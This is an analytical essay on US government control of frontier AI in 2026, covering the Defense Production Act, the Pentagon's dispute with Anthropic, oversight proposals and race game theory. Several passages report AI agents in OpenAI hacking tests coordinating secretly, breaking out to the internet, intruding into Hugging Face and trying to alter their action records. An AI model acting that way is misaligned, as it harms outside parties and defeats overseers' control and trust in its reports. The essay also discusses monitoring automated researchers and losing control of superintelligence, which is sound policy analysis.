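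The act has limits. The president must find that the material in question is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The scarcity requirement is hard to apply to AI because a company can copy a model as often as it likes, so the government might have to argue that the chips that run it are the scarce material. Under the regulations, a company may also reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

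Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that a defence bill of December 2025 moved the date from January to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* explains that a stopgap funding law, which Trump signed in early September, extended the act again for as long as the stopgap lasts, until 11 December 2026 at the latest. In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031 and restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public-health emergencies. The restriction is milder than it looks, since the president can declare a national emergency himself. Even so, the committee's support for it is some evidence against the view that the country is on its way to commandeering the AI industry.

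Presidents also use the Defense Production Act for many purposes other than AI. In October 2026 Trump said he would invoke it to spend $150 million on petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas and diesel production* (2026). Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute complains in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that it has become a general tool of presidential intervention in the economy. As such uses spread, an order directed at AI would seem less unusual.

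### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Washington came closest to using Title I on a frontier AI company in February 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon the previous July. Its terms barred the use of Claude, the company's family of models, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon at first accepted them. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts include standard language permitting "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act if the company did not agree by that Friday.

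Whether he could have done so depends on what he would have ordered. If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms, and the act's broad language on allocation would support that argument. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the product and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. Rozenshtein thinks the wording of the act slightly favours the government here, though neither side is certain to win.

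An order to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused certain tasks would be much harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the act does not clearly let a president order a company to make one. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat a company's choices about how its model behaves as expression. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One magistrate judge refused the request, though the FBI was relying on a weaker law.

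Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed what companies did. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic did not agree, and Hegseth announced that he would instead treat the company as a supply-chain risk. He formally did so on 3 March under two procurement laws. The Pentagon could now stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Rozenshtein had pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as essential to national defence and the other treated it as a danger to national defence.

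Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law, and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under section 3252. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by acting from "a desire to make a public example" of the company. On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one.

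The courts differed mainly over whether a supplier must mean harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Washington panel did not dispute the California court's findings that section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. But the panel read the 2018 act as requiring only a reasonable finding of risk. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge would have required malice under both laws.

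The majority's reasoning could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court still found it significant that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send out updates. Every AI developer trains and updates its models. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can probably exclude any supplier whose terms it finds too restrictive, provided it can point to some evidence of refusals.

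Seventeen former national-security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, asked the court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their complaint that "the designation decision came first, with rationales supplied after the fact". Hegseth did announce the designation four days before he signed the formal finding. The officials also feared that AI companies would stop building safeguards that might offend the Pentagon. Many of the signatories MeriTalk names held senior posts under Democratic presidents, so a reader may discount their view of the administration's motives, but the dates of the announcement and the finding are on record.

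The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Jared Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Samuel Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He explained that the military's suppliers develop weapons and Anthropic's terms forbid that (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Other accounts of the dispute describe the terms more narrowly, mentioning two restrictions.

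Michael has a serious point about dependence. A military that builds its systems around a model needs to know that the model will work in wartime, and a supplier that can veto particular operations has power that voters never gave it. The Pentagon could have met this concern by ending the contract and buying from someone else. It went further and barred its contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, which raised the question of whether it was punishing the supplier.

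Exclusion hurt Anthropic, but the company kept the restrictions that Hegseth had demanded it drop. Anthropic claims billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has established that figure. It could hold out because most of its customers are civilians. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that it listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. A conventional arms manufacturer, with the Pentagon as its main customer, would have found it much harder to refuse.

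### New powers over automated research

Procurement law affects companies that want military business, but it gives officials very little information about how companies use their models to develop successor models. Chan and colleagues want new powers that address this practice, in three groups: ways to observe it, ways to control its pace, and preparation for its consequences.

Chan and colleagues would first have companies send standard reports to the government and to outside auditors. They start there because the important systems will be used inside the companies, perhaps months before the public sees them, and rules that apply when a product goes on sale would miss most of that use. The reports should help officials judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, for instance by recording whether research is held up by a lack of chips or data, or by long training runs. They should also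 help officials notice when one has begun, using measures such as how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.

Further reports would cover who decides to give AI systems a larger part in research, how people supervise those systems, and what has gone wrong. Governments could also require independent tests before a company uses a new model internally. Chan and colleagues would reserve the strictest rules for companies at the frontier of automated AI research, or above some threshold of ability, which they leave for policymakers to set. The threshold would have to be high enough to spare firms that pose little danger, but low enough for the rules to take effect before the acceleration starts.

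A government could pace the process by making further development conditional on safety measures, such as reliable monitoring of the automated researchers. It could also require companies to run certain tests on networks disconnected from the outside world. An incident in July 2026 lends some support to this proposal. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on separate hacking tests, supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and data), and tried to alter the records of their actions. A properly isolated network might have contained them, although OpenAI had believed they were already isolated.

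Governments could also influence the direction of research without forbidding anything. Chan and colleagues mention tax incentives, prizes, allocations of computing power and advance promises to buy a product as ways to support safety research or treatments for neglected diseases. They also suggest that countries work together by sharing incident reports, running war games and developing ways to verify a future agreement on the pace of AI.

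Chan and colleagues want officials to write emergency plans for a collapse in employment, a geopolitical crisis or a loss of control over AI systems, and to learn to use AI in their own work so that they can respond faster. They also want limits on the government's use of AI. Agencies might have to publish the rules that govern how their systems behave, or buy only systems that refuse to break the law. Citizens would get access to AI that can detect and contest unlawful government actions.

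This programme partly addresses Aschenbrenner's complaint that regulation is too slow for an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues agree that progress would be too fast for normal policymaking, so they want legislatures to prepare powers in advance and activate them when evidence of danger or benefit appears. An official who already had the authority to pause a training run would not need to wait two years for a statute. But Congress would have to grant that authority while the danger still seemed remote, and in September 2026 it extended even the Defense Production Act, which is more than seventy years old, by less than three months.

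Powers held in reserve can also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use them to help a favoured company, and the Anthropic dispute makes that warning more credible. A federal judge found that officials had used a procurement law to make an example of a company that disagreed with them in public, and the penalty was only the loss of military business. An order to halt a company's research during an intelligence explosion could put it permanently behind its rivals within weeks. Fixed criteria for every company would make favouritism harder but also reduce the discretion that officials would want in a fast-moving emergency, and the proposals do not settle how to balance the two.

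### Shares, an accord and a task force

The dispute led people to discuss nationalisation openly. Futurism reported in March 2026 that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, predicted that the industry would bring nationalisation on itself if it took away white-collar jobs and also refused to work with the military. The journalist Kevin Roose worried that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was an early rehearsal for nationalisation. Karp sells software to the military, so he has an interest in making his argument. Altman's comment is more telling, since it shows that a government project has some appeal even to someone who would lose control under it.

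Government shareholdings are closer to happening. Kalash notes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, and that Washington has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. In India, the government may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support. Kalash thinks companies might welcome such arrangements, because giving up a small stake could cost them less than hostile regulation or a forced break-up. This also worries him, because a government that owns part of a company has a reason not to investigate it.

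He would therefore put any shares in a public fund with little or no voting power, separate from the agencies that regulate or buy AI. The shareholding would then bring the public some of the profits but give the national-security agencies no say over research. State ownership can give the government less control than a strict contract does, so reports of a 5% stake are weak evidence that a takeover is coming.

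On 29 September, Trump and executives of six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. The companies promised to use internal controls and outside auditors, but courts cannot enforce those promises. Like the voluntary commitments of 2023, the accord is a weak form of state control, although a company that broke a promise made alongside the president would risk angering him.

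On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. The appointment brings AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies, as one would expect under either forecast. The force could become the nucleus of a government project, or one more office that receives reports from companies and coordinates other departments. The power to give companies orders would settle which it is, as would a budget for computing, but its name and the choice of leader do not.

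### Which forecast fits better so far

The events of 2026 fit gradual control better than they fit the Project. The US government threatened to compel one company, excluded it from military supply chains, discussed shareholdings and signed a voluntary accord. Each of these steps left the companies separate. If anything, Anthropic moved further from state ownership when it sold shares to the public. In 2024, when many people would have found the idea far-fetched, Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that the national-security agencies would take a much closer interest in frontier AI. But that closer interest is also part of the forecast of gradual control.

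He expected a frightening event, perhaps a system that hacked infrastructure on its own, to push the government into taking over. In July, AI agents broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, without instructions to do so, and the administration responded in the following months with an accord and a task force. This was a modest test of his prediction and counts somewhat against it, though an attack that cut off electricity or killed people might bring a very different reaction.

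Some of the evidence fits neither forecast. A government steadily gaining control over AI would be unlikely to have rescinded Biden's reporting requirements, and the House committee's bill would narrow the president's power of compulsion. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, the state draws the leading companies into a common effort, but the Pentagon pushed one of them out. State power over AI companies seems to have grown unevenly, depending on which officials were in office and which company had annoyed them, and neither forecast leaves much room for that kind of politics.

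It is too early to say that Aschenbrenner was wrong. He expects the core researchers to move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028, a period that had barely begun by November 2026. He also expects the change to come suddenly, as the response to Covid did, so a quiet year beforehand is little evidence against his prediction. Stronger evidence for it would be money from Congress for a government-run computing centre, a formal agreement to combine the leading companies' research, or the transfer of their best researchers to one guarded site. A law that lets officials stop a training run, or security clearances for everyone who can reach the weights of a frontier model, would be evidence for a serious form of gradual control. The full appeals court's decision on Anthropic may come sooner than any of these, and it will affect how freely the Pentagon can use the measure it has already tried.

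## The case for leaving frontier AI with private companies

Opponents of state control agree that the government should neither own frontier AI development nor run it as a secret military project, because they expect officials to manage it badly or use it for political ends. They see the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as another example of what happens when officials gain power over a technology. Some also doubt that there is any emergency to justify a takeover. Most would accept some rules for AI, and a few want large public programmes.

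### Whether the government could run it

The economist Tyler Cowen has called himself a "state capacity libertarian". He wants a government that does few things and does them very well. State capacity, as he uses the term, is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. He discussed this in February in Sullivan and Finer's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), a podcast interview with two former national-security officials from the Biden White House. Jon Finer estimated that 10,000 people with doctorates in science and engineering had left the federal government in the first year of President Trump's second term. Cowen agreed that the government had lost a lot of talent, and said it was "flushing some of our state capacity down the toilet". He prefers Trump's AI policies to what he thinks the Democrats would have done, but he had yet to see any gains from the administration's use of AI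 in government.

Money alone might not be enough for a state AI project to hire and keep leading AI experts. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, objects to plans that treat hiring them as a matter of "cutting a bigger check". He thinks people who have not worked on advanced computing in both industry and government tend to underestimate how hard it is for the government to keep staff whom industry also wants.

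Supporters of state control can reply that the government does not need to employ the experts. The Hamiltonian Journal points out that when the United States had to arm itself quickly in 1940, President Roosevelt did not nationalise Detroit's factories or seize General Motors. Private firms built what the state ordered. Aschenbrenner's joint venture would likewise use the companies' own researchers. This is a good answer to the objection that civil servants would have to write the code.

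It is a weaker answer to Cowen, who has long compared the large defence contractors to state-owned enterprises. He has become more hopeful because start-ups such as Palantir and Anduril have made "end runs" around them. Outsiders can do that only while they are free to compete, and a consortium of all the leading AI companies would leave few outsiders. The consortium would probably resemble the old contractors, which Aschenbrenner takes as his model. Cowen adds that firms find it harder to survive in defence work when the government demands political loyalty, and he named Anthropic as a case that Washington might "blow".

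*Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for AI, draws the opposite lesson from weak institutions. A government that needs years to build the expertise to oversee a transformative technology must start before the technology arrives. Cowen's principles seem to allow this, since he objects to incompetent government more than to government as such. The argument supports hiring experts and collecting information now, but it does little to show that the same government could take control of the industry within a year or two.

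### The record of political control

Adam Thierer argues from history in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He wrote it in June, after Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take a 50% stake in each of the largest AI companies. Sanders would take the shares through a one-time tax paid in stock, according to *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*. Trump administration officials had also reportedly discussed acquiring stakes. Thierer rejects both ideas and considers a minority shareholding or a profit-sharing "partnership" a soft form of nationalisation.

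His first argument is that nobody knows in advance which methods or companies will succeed. A few years ago, the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. In a competitive market, investors and customers find out by trial and error. A government that owns part of the industry has to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, which gives firms a reason to put effort into pleasing officials.

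Thierer's main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to decide which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. The economist Alfred Kahn had explained in 1971 why such bodies end up protecting the companies they supervise. A regulator responsible for a service depends on the existing companies to provide it, and so gradually comes to identify their interests with the public's. After President Carter put Kahn on the board in the late 1970s, Kahn concluded that abolishing it was the only effective solution, and he helped Congress do so.

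But the airlines were private throughout. The case shows the danger of letting officials control prices and entry, whoever owns the companies, so it would count against a badly designed licensing system for AI as much as against public ownership. It has little bearing on a rule that makes companies guard their model weights, since such a rule does not decide who may compete. Thierer has a closer example in U.S. Steel, where the government used its special share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Kalash's proposal to hold public shares without votes would prevent that abuse.

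State direction has also had successes. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Fortune's AI editor, who notes that the government funded the Manhattan Project, the space race and early research on AI. Thierer cites the internet as proof of what entrepreneurs achieve when they need no permission. The internet grew out of a network that the Pentagon paid for, but it became a mass industry only after companies were free to build on it, so both sides can cite it as evidence.

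Thierer is more persuasive about speech. People increasingly get their information from AI models, and an official with power over a model's developer could influence what it tells them. He points to Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war and their late-night jokes about the president. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* predicts that the designers of a government model would trust different newspapers depending on which party is in power.

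Private owners can slant a model too, and voters cannot remove them. Having several companies with different biases protects users, who can switch if they distrust one. A merger would remove that choice, but security rules and safety tests would mostly preserve it.

Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) proposes that developers train AI models to refuse to take part in abuses. It recalls the "cypherpunks", activists who promoted encryption because they did not trust governments to keep their promises about privacy. The comparison is imperfect because an encrypted message stays secret even from an official who controls the network, as long as the user keeps the key, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it. The safeguard would therefore last only as long as the state left the weights with a company willing to refuse.

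### Companies that ask for rules

The case for leaving AI alone has become harder to make because some of the companies' leaders do not argue for it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "sensible A.I. regulation" in 2025. He has since written that the most powerful systems may soon look less like aircraft, which inspectors and engineering standards can keep safe, and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder asks why a technology that its own builders describe this way remains almost entirely unregulated.

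Thierer's explanation for such requests is that established companies often welcome regulation because it keeps out new competitors. He expects AI firms to shut out rivals in this way once they have government protection. A chief executive can sincerely fear his product and also profit from rules that smaller firms cannot afford to follow, so the design of the rule is better evidence of his motives than the request alone. The threshold that Chan and colleagues propose, for example, would burden the incumbents and exempt most start-ups.

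A company can ask for regulation without wanting the government to take it over. Daalder's comparison seems to support licensing more than government ownership, since private companies run civilian nuclear plants under close supervision in the United States. Thierer himself accepts "generally applicable regulations" as an alternative to nationalisation. His disagreement with Amodei is probably over how strict and how specific to AI the rules should be.

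### What the atomic monopoly did

Both sides also cite the example of the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the country's nuclear plants and material after 1946. James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, called it a cautionary tale in an article for The Hill. In the passage OODA Loop reproduces, he says the government put weapons ahead of electricity, which could otherwise have become almost free for consumers over time.

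The Commission's main task in its early years was indeed to supply material for bombs, and civilian power had to wait. But it is very doubtful that private ownership would have made nuclear electricity almost free, because most of the cost lies in building the plant, and companies would still have had to pay for concrete, steel and borrowed money.

The dates also make it hard to blame the monopoly for the later collapse in reactor orders. Congress ended the monopoly in 1954 by allowing companies to own reactors under licence, although the government still owned the fuel for another decade. The first full-scale American civilian nuclear plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, with a reactor that came out of the navy's programme. Utilities ordered reactors in large numbers in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Orders then collapsed, two decades after the monopoly had ended, as construction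 costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, offer a different explanation. They count only 11 deaths from nuclear power in the United States in 70 years, and think the industry lost public trust because people associated it with nuclear weapons and feared radiation they could not see. If they are right, the industry's military origin hurt it more than its form of ownership did, and an AI project under the Pentagon could lose public trust in the same way even if the government took no shares in the companies.

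The nuclear precedent applies to AI only in part. In 1946 there was no civilian nuclear industry to disrupt, while a comparable monopoly over AI would take products away from people who already use them. The eight years that the nuclear monopoly lasted would also be a very long time in AI. On the other hand, frontier AI is harder to divide into military and civilian parts. America eventually let companies own nuclear power stations while the state kept the bombs, but an AI model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the spy who exploits them. A defender of state control can argue that the government should hold such a model until it knows how to release it safely. Even then, the postwar experience suggests that the law should set an end date for that control.

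The Atomic Energy Commission was supposed to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1974 largely because the two duties conflicted. A government that owned an AI project and also judged whether its models were safe would have the same conflict of interest.

### Where the Manhattan Project comparison breaks down

When nobody can define the goal of AI development, it helps to have several organisations trying different approaches. When the United States committed itself to the atomic bomb in 1942, officials knew roughly what the weapon would be made of and that a test would show whether it worked. AI developers have no such specification. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, doubt that anyone would necessarily know, even afterwards, whether a company had built AGI. Chessen and Martell worry that private investment is already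 too concentrated on one family of methods, and that China might succeed with another.

A single project can also try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did because nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work. But its leaders agreed on the goal and were unsure only how to reach it. An AI project would also have to decide what the system should be good at, and a military sponsor would have its own priorities.

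Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and Chessen, a former diplomat now at the RAND Corporation, expect AGI to be useful in countless fields, unlike the atomic bomb, which had only one customer. They follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who holds that a country's technological power depends mainly on how widely it uses inventions. A secret project might therefore produce the best model in the world and still leave the country behind a rival that used a slightly worse one throughout its hospitals, factories and schools. The AI Now Institute, usually a critic of the AI companies, makes a related point, warning that promoting national monopolies "does not necessarily lead to national competitiveness" (AI Now Institute).

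Chessen and Martell, however, propose a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo rather than leaving frontier AI to the market. It would provide federal money for research, energy supply and safety, and set up offices to help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices help farmers. Their objection is to secrecy and military command, so they agree with Thierer only in part.

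Supporters of the Project can answer that the state only needs to hold back the newest models while older ones spread through the economy. A column in Hindustan Times' *AI wars* predicts something like this, with work on the most powerful systems under regulation or national-security control and lesser models causing most of the disruption. That would preserve many of the benefits as long as the older models were nearly as good. In an intelligence explosion, the gap between older and newer models would grow quickly, and so would the benefits lost by keeping the best systems secret.

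The third difference is that private investors, who had no reason to pay for an atomic bomb, have so far paid for frontier AI. This weakens the case for public funding only as long as they keep paying. Schneier on Security argues that they probably won't, because the leading models perform similarly, which pushes prices down, and because free and Chinese competitors are only months behind. If that is right, a state that bought the companies would own an asset that quickly loses value. The threat of a takeover could also drive investors away. The Hindustan Times column points out that they lose their money if superintelligence fails to arrive and might lose control of it to Washington if it does.

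### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the forecast behind a state project is mistaken. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects, but over decades. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that people can no longer control.

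Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the difference between inventing a method and getting people to use it. A laboratory may suddenly find a better way to train models. Someone then has to build a product with it, individuals have to learn to use the product, and organisations have to change how they work. They cite research on electrification, which did little for measured productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned the whole building around production lines.

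Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor had spotted the problem first. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, though this use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The survey is now old, but the argument does not depend on it.

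If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments have time to regulate each use of AI as it appears, as regulators did for automated trading after the "flash crash" of 2010. They therefore prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would worsen familiar problems such as inequality if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

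The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, which forecasts an intelligence explosion, was surprised that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hardly discussed self-improving AI in "AI as Normal Technology". They reply in a guide to the essay that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation or the slow pace of experiments on people. In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

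That concession matters because an AI company that uses a model in its own research has no outside customer to persuade. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories is therefore weak evidence about the process that Aschenbrenner fears. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a company's internal test. One could call such a test a kind of deployment, but then government would need to oversee what happens inside the companies, as Chan and colleagues propose.

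In May 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but thought the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary restrictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* concedes that an attacker does not have to wait for slow-moving organisations. The paper calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the ordinary legislative process. It argues that a measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

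They expect any attempt to limit dangerous AI to a few trusted parties to become steadily more intrusive. Like Khanna, they think AI has no equivalent of uranium that a government could guard, and that rivals and freely downloadable models match the best systems within months. A government trying to stop this spread would have to restrict those downloads, then approve each new release, and perhaps control where researchers travel. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

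Resilience measures include paying people to report software flaws, helping schools and power grids test their defences, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They protect against attackers with or without AI. They would be useful under any of the forecasts, and a supporter of the Project could adopt them all. The two sides disagree about how much it would help to delay the spread of a dangerous model by a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor would use such a delay to strengthen defences, but think it too short to rely on. Someone who expects years of AI progress within those months might consider the delay the most valuable thing a government could obtain.

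Their programme would also require Congress to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies to work together and warn hospitals and small firms about new threats. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government is not known for doing this well. They suspect that emergency powers are tempting partly because a president can use them alone. Cowen's doubts about state capacity therefore apply to resilience as well, though a failed programme to protect hospitals would leave the country less exposed than a failed attempt to run all of frontier AI.

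## The case that a national race defeats itself

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming, some critics of the Project accept the whole forecast and argue that it makes a race between countries a mistake. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) borrow two assumptions from advocates such as Aschenbrenner: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed about AI and concerned above all with their own survival. Without defending these assumptions, they argue that anyone who holds both should expect a race to go badly, even for the winner.

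Such an argument doesn't apply to people who reject its premises, like a general who expects AI to improve drones and logistics and little more. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can try to keep a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. They criticise the case for a crash programme, which depends on the idea that coming second would be intolerable.

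### Three dangers

Nuclear powers deter attack by threatening to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman argue that if an American project seemed about to take that ability away from China or Russia, either country might try to stop the project before it finished. A cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories could remove the American lead, and leaders in Beijing might gamble that the war would stay limited. In one war game they cite, countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

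They consider three ways a project might escape attack. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The project might stay secret, but its construction, power use and hiring would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, which implies a race so close that either side could lose by slowing down for safety. Better security could stop spies from copying the model weights and arming the rival, but the rival would then have more reason to use force.

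But a motive for an attack does not make one likely. The attacker would have to believe that the project was close to success, and would have to risk nuclear war now to avoid a defeat that might never come. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites two similar choices from the Cold War. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The comparison is imperfect, because the owner of superintelligence could supposedly dictate terms to its rivals, whereas a nuclear-armed Soviet Union could not dictate terms to America.

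The leading state could also try to reassure the others. Aschenbrenner proposes that it offer them a share of the benefits and promise not to attack. But a state with a decisive military advantage could break that promise with few consequences, and its rivals would know this beforehand. If Katzke and Futerman's assumptions hold, the risk of attack is real, though nobody can say how large it is.

A project that escaped attack might still lose control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it is both worse and more likely if AI can provide a decisive advantage, as the case for a race assumes. It would be worse because a system able to defeat the world's armies could also defeat its owner's. It would be more likely because only a very fast rise in ability could produce such an advantage. If AI improved slowly, rivals would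 see the leader pulling away and have time to catch up or intervene. A fast rise leaves little time to work out how to control each new system, and a method that works on one may fail on a far more capable successor.

This is probably their best argument. An advocate can answer that the leader could spend part of its lead on safety, as Aschenbrenner wants, and that automated researchers could work on control as well as on new models. But both answers work only if the lead is comfortable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that competitors would put most of their people and AI systems to work on making models more capable. There would then be less safety research at each stage than if everyone had gone slowly.

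Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why a rational state might build superintelligence despite the risk to everyone. Suppose the United States is about to build it and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States waits, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. On these assumptions, the United States should build. But the 20% is not fixed, and an agreement that brought it below 10% would make waiting the better choice.

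Their third danger is that a state keeps control of its superintelligence but loses its democracy. Whoever commanded the system would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts as over foreign armies, and a rushed, secret project would leave little time to build restraints. This is a strong reason for Americans to oppose a race, but it may not deter the leaders who decide whether to race. A president might welcome the extra power, and China's leaders have no comparable checks to lose. Katzke and Futerman model each state as a single actor that wants to survive, but a state can survive the end of its democracy, so this danger would not necessarily deter it.

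### Which game the two countries are playing

Even if a race is bad for everyone, it might still happen, because each government could prefer that both hold back and yet find it safer to race. This depends on how governments rank four outcomes. Suppose one government scores them as follows, with higher numbers better.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4 | 0 |
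| **We race** | 3 | 1 |

Holding back scores 4 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. Racing scores 3 if the rival holds back and 1 if the rival races. The better choice therefore depends on the probability p that the rival holds back. On average, holding back scores 4p and racing scores 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so holding back is better when p is above one half. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

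If the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. That is always one point more than holding back, however much each government trusts the other. Both governments therefore race and score 1 each, although they would each have scored 4 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual argument for racing assumes that real governments face one.

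The disagreement is therefore largely about whether racing alone deserves a 3 or a 5. Katzke and Futerman's case is incomplete here, because much of the danger they describe comes from competition, and a state whose rival really is holding back faces less of that danger. It would still risk an attack and might still lose control, but with less pressure to cut corners, it could take more time over safety. Someone who thinks developers can control superintelligence if they have enough time could reasonably score racing alone above mutual restraint, while someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control it would score racing alone well below.

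Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs one argument at a time. At first, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, but racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, arguing that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Restraint now does as well as racing only if the rival is certain to hold back. It becomes the better choice when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, arguing that cooperation would bring further benefits. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much governments could gain by working together.

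Katzke and Futerman warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, since the ranking of the outcomes determines which game it is. But the numbers do affect how much trust restraint requires. They score mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1, and holding back while the rival races at 0. With those scores, restraint has the higher expected score as long as the chance that the rival holds back is above one in nine. This fits their claim that checks on a treaty could be adequate even if far from perfect.

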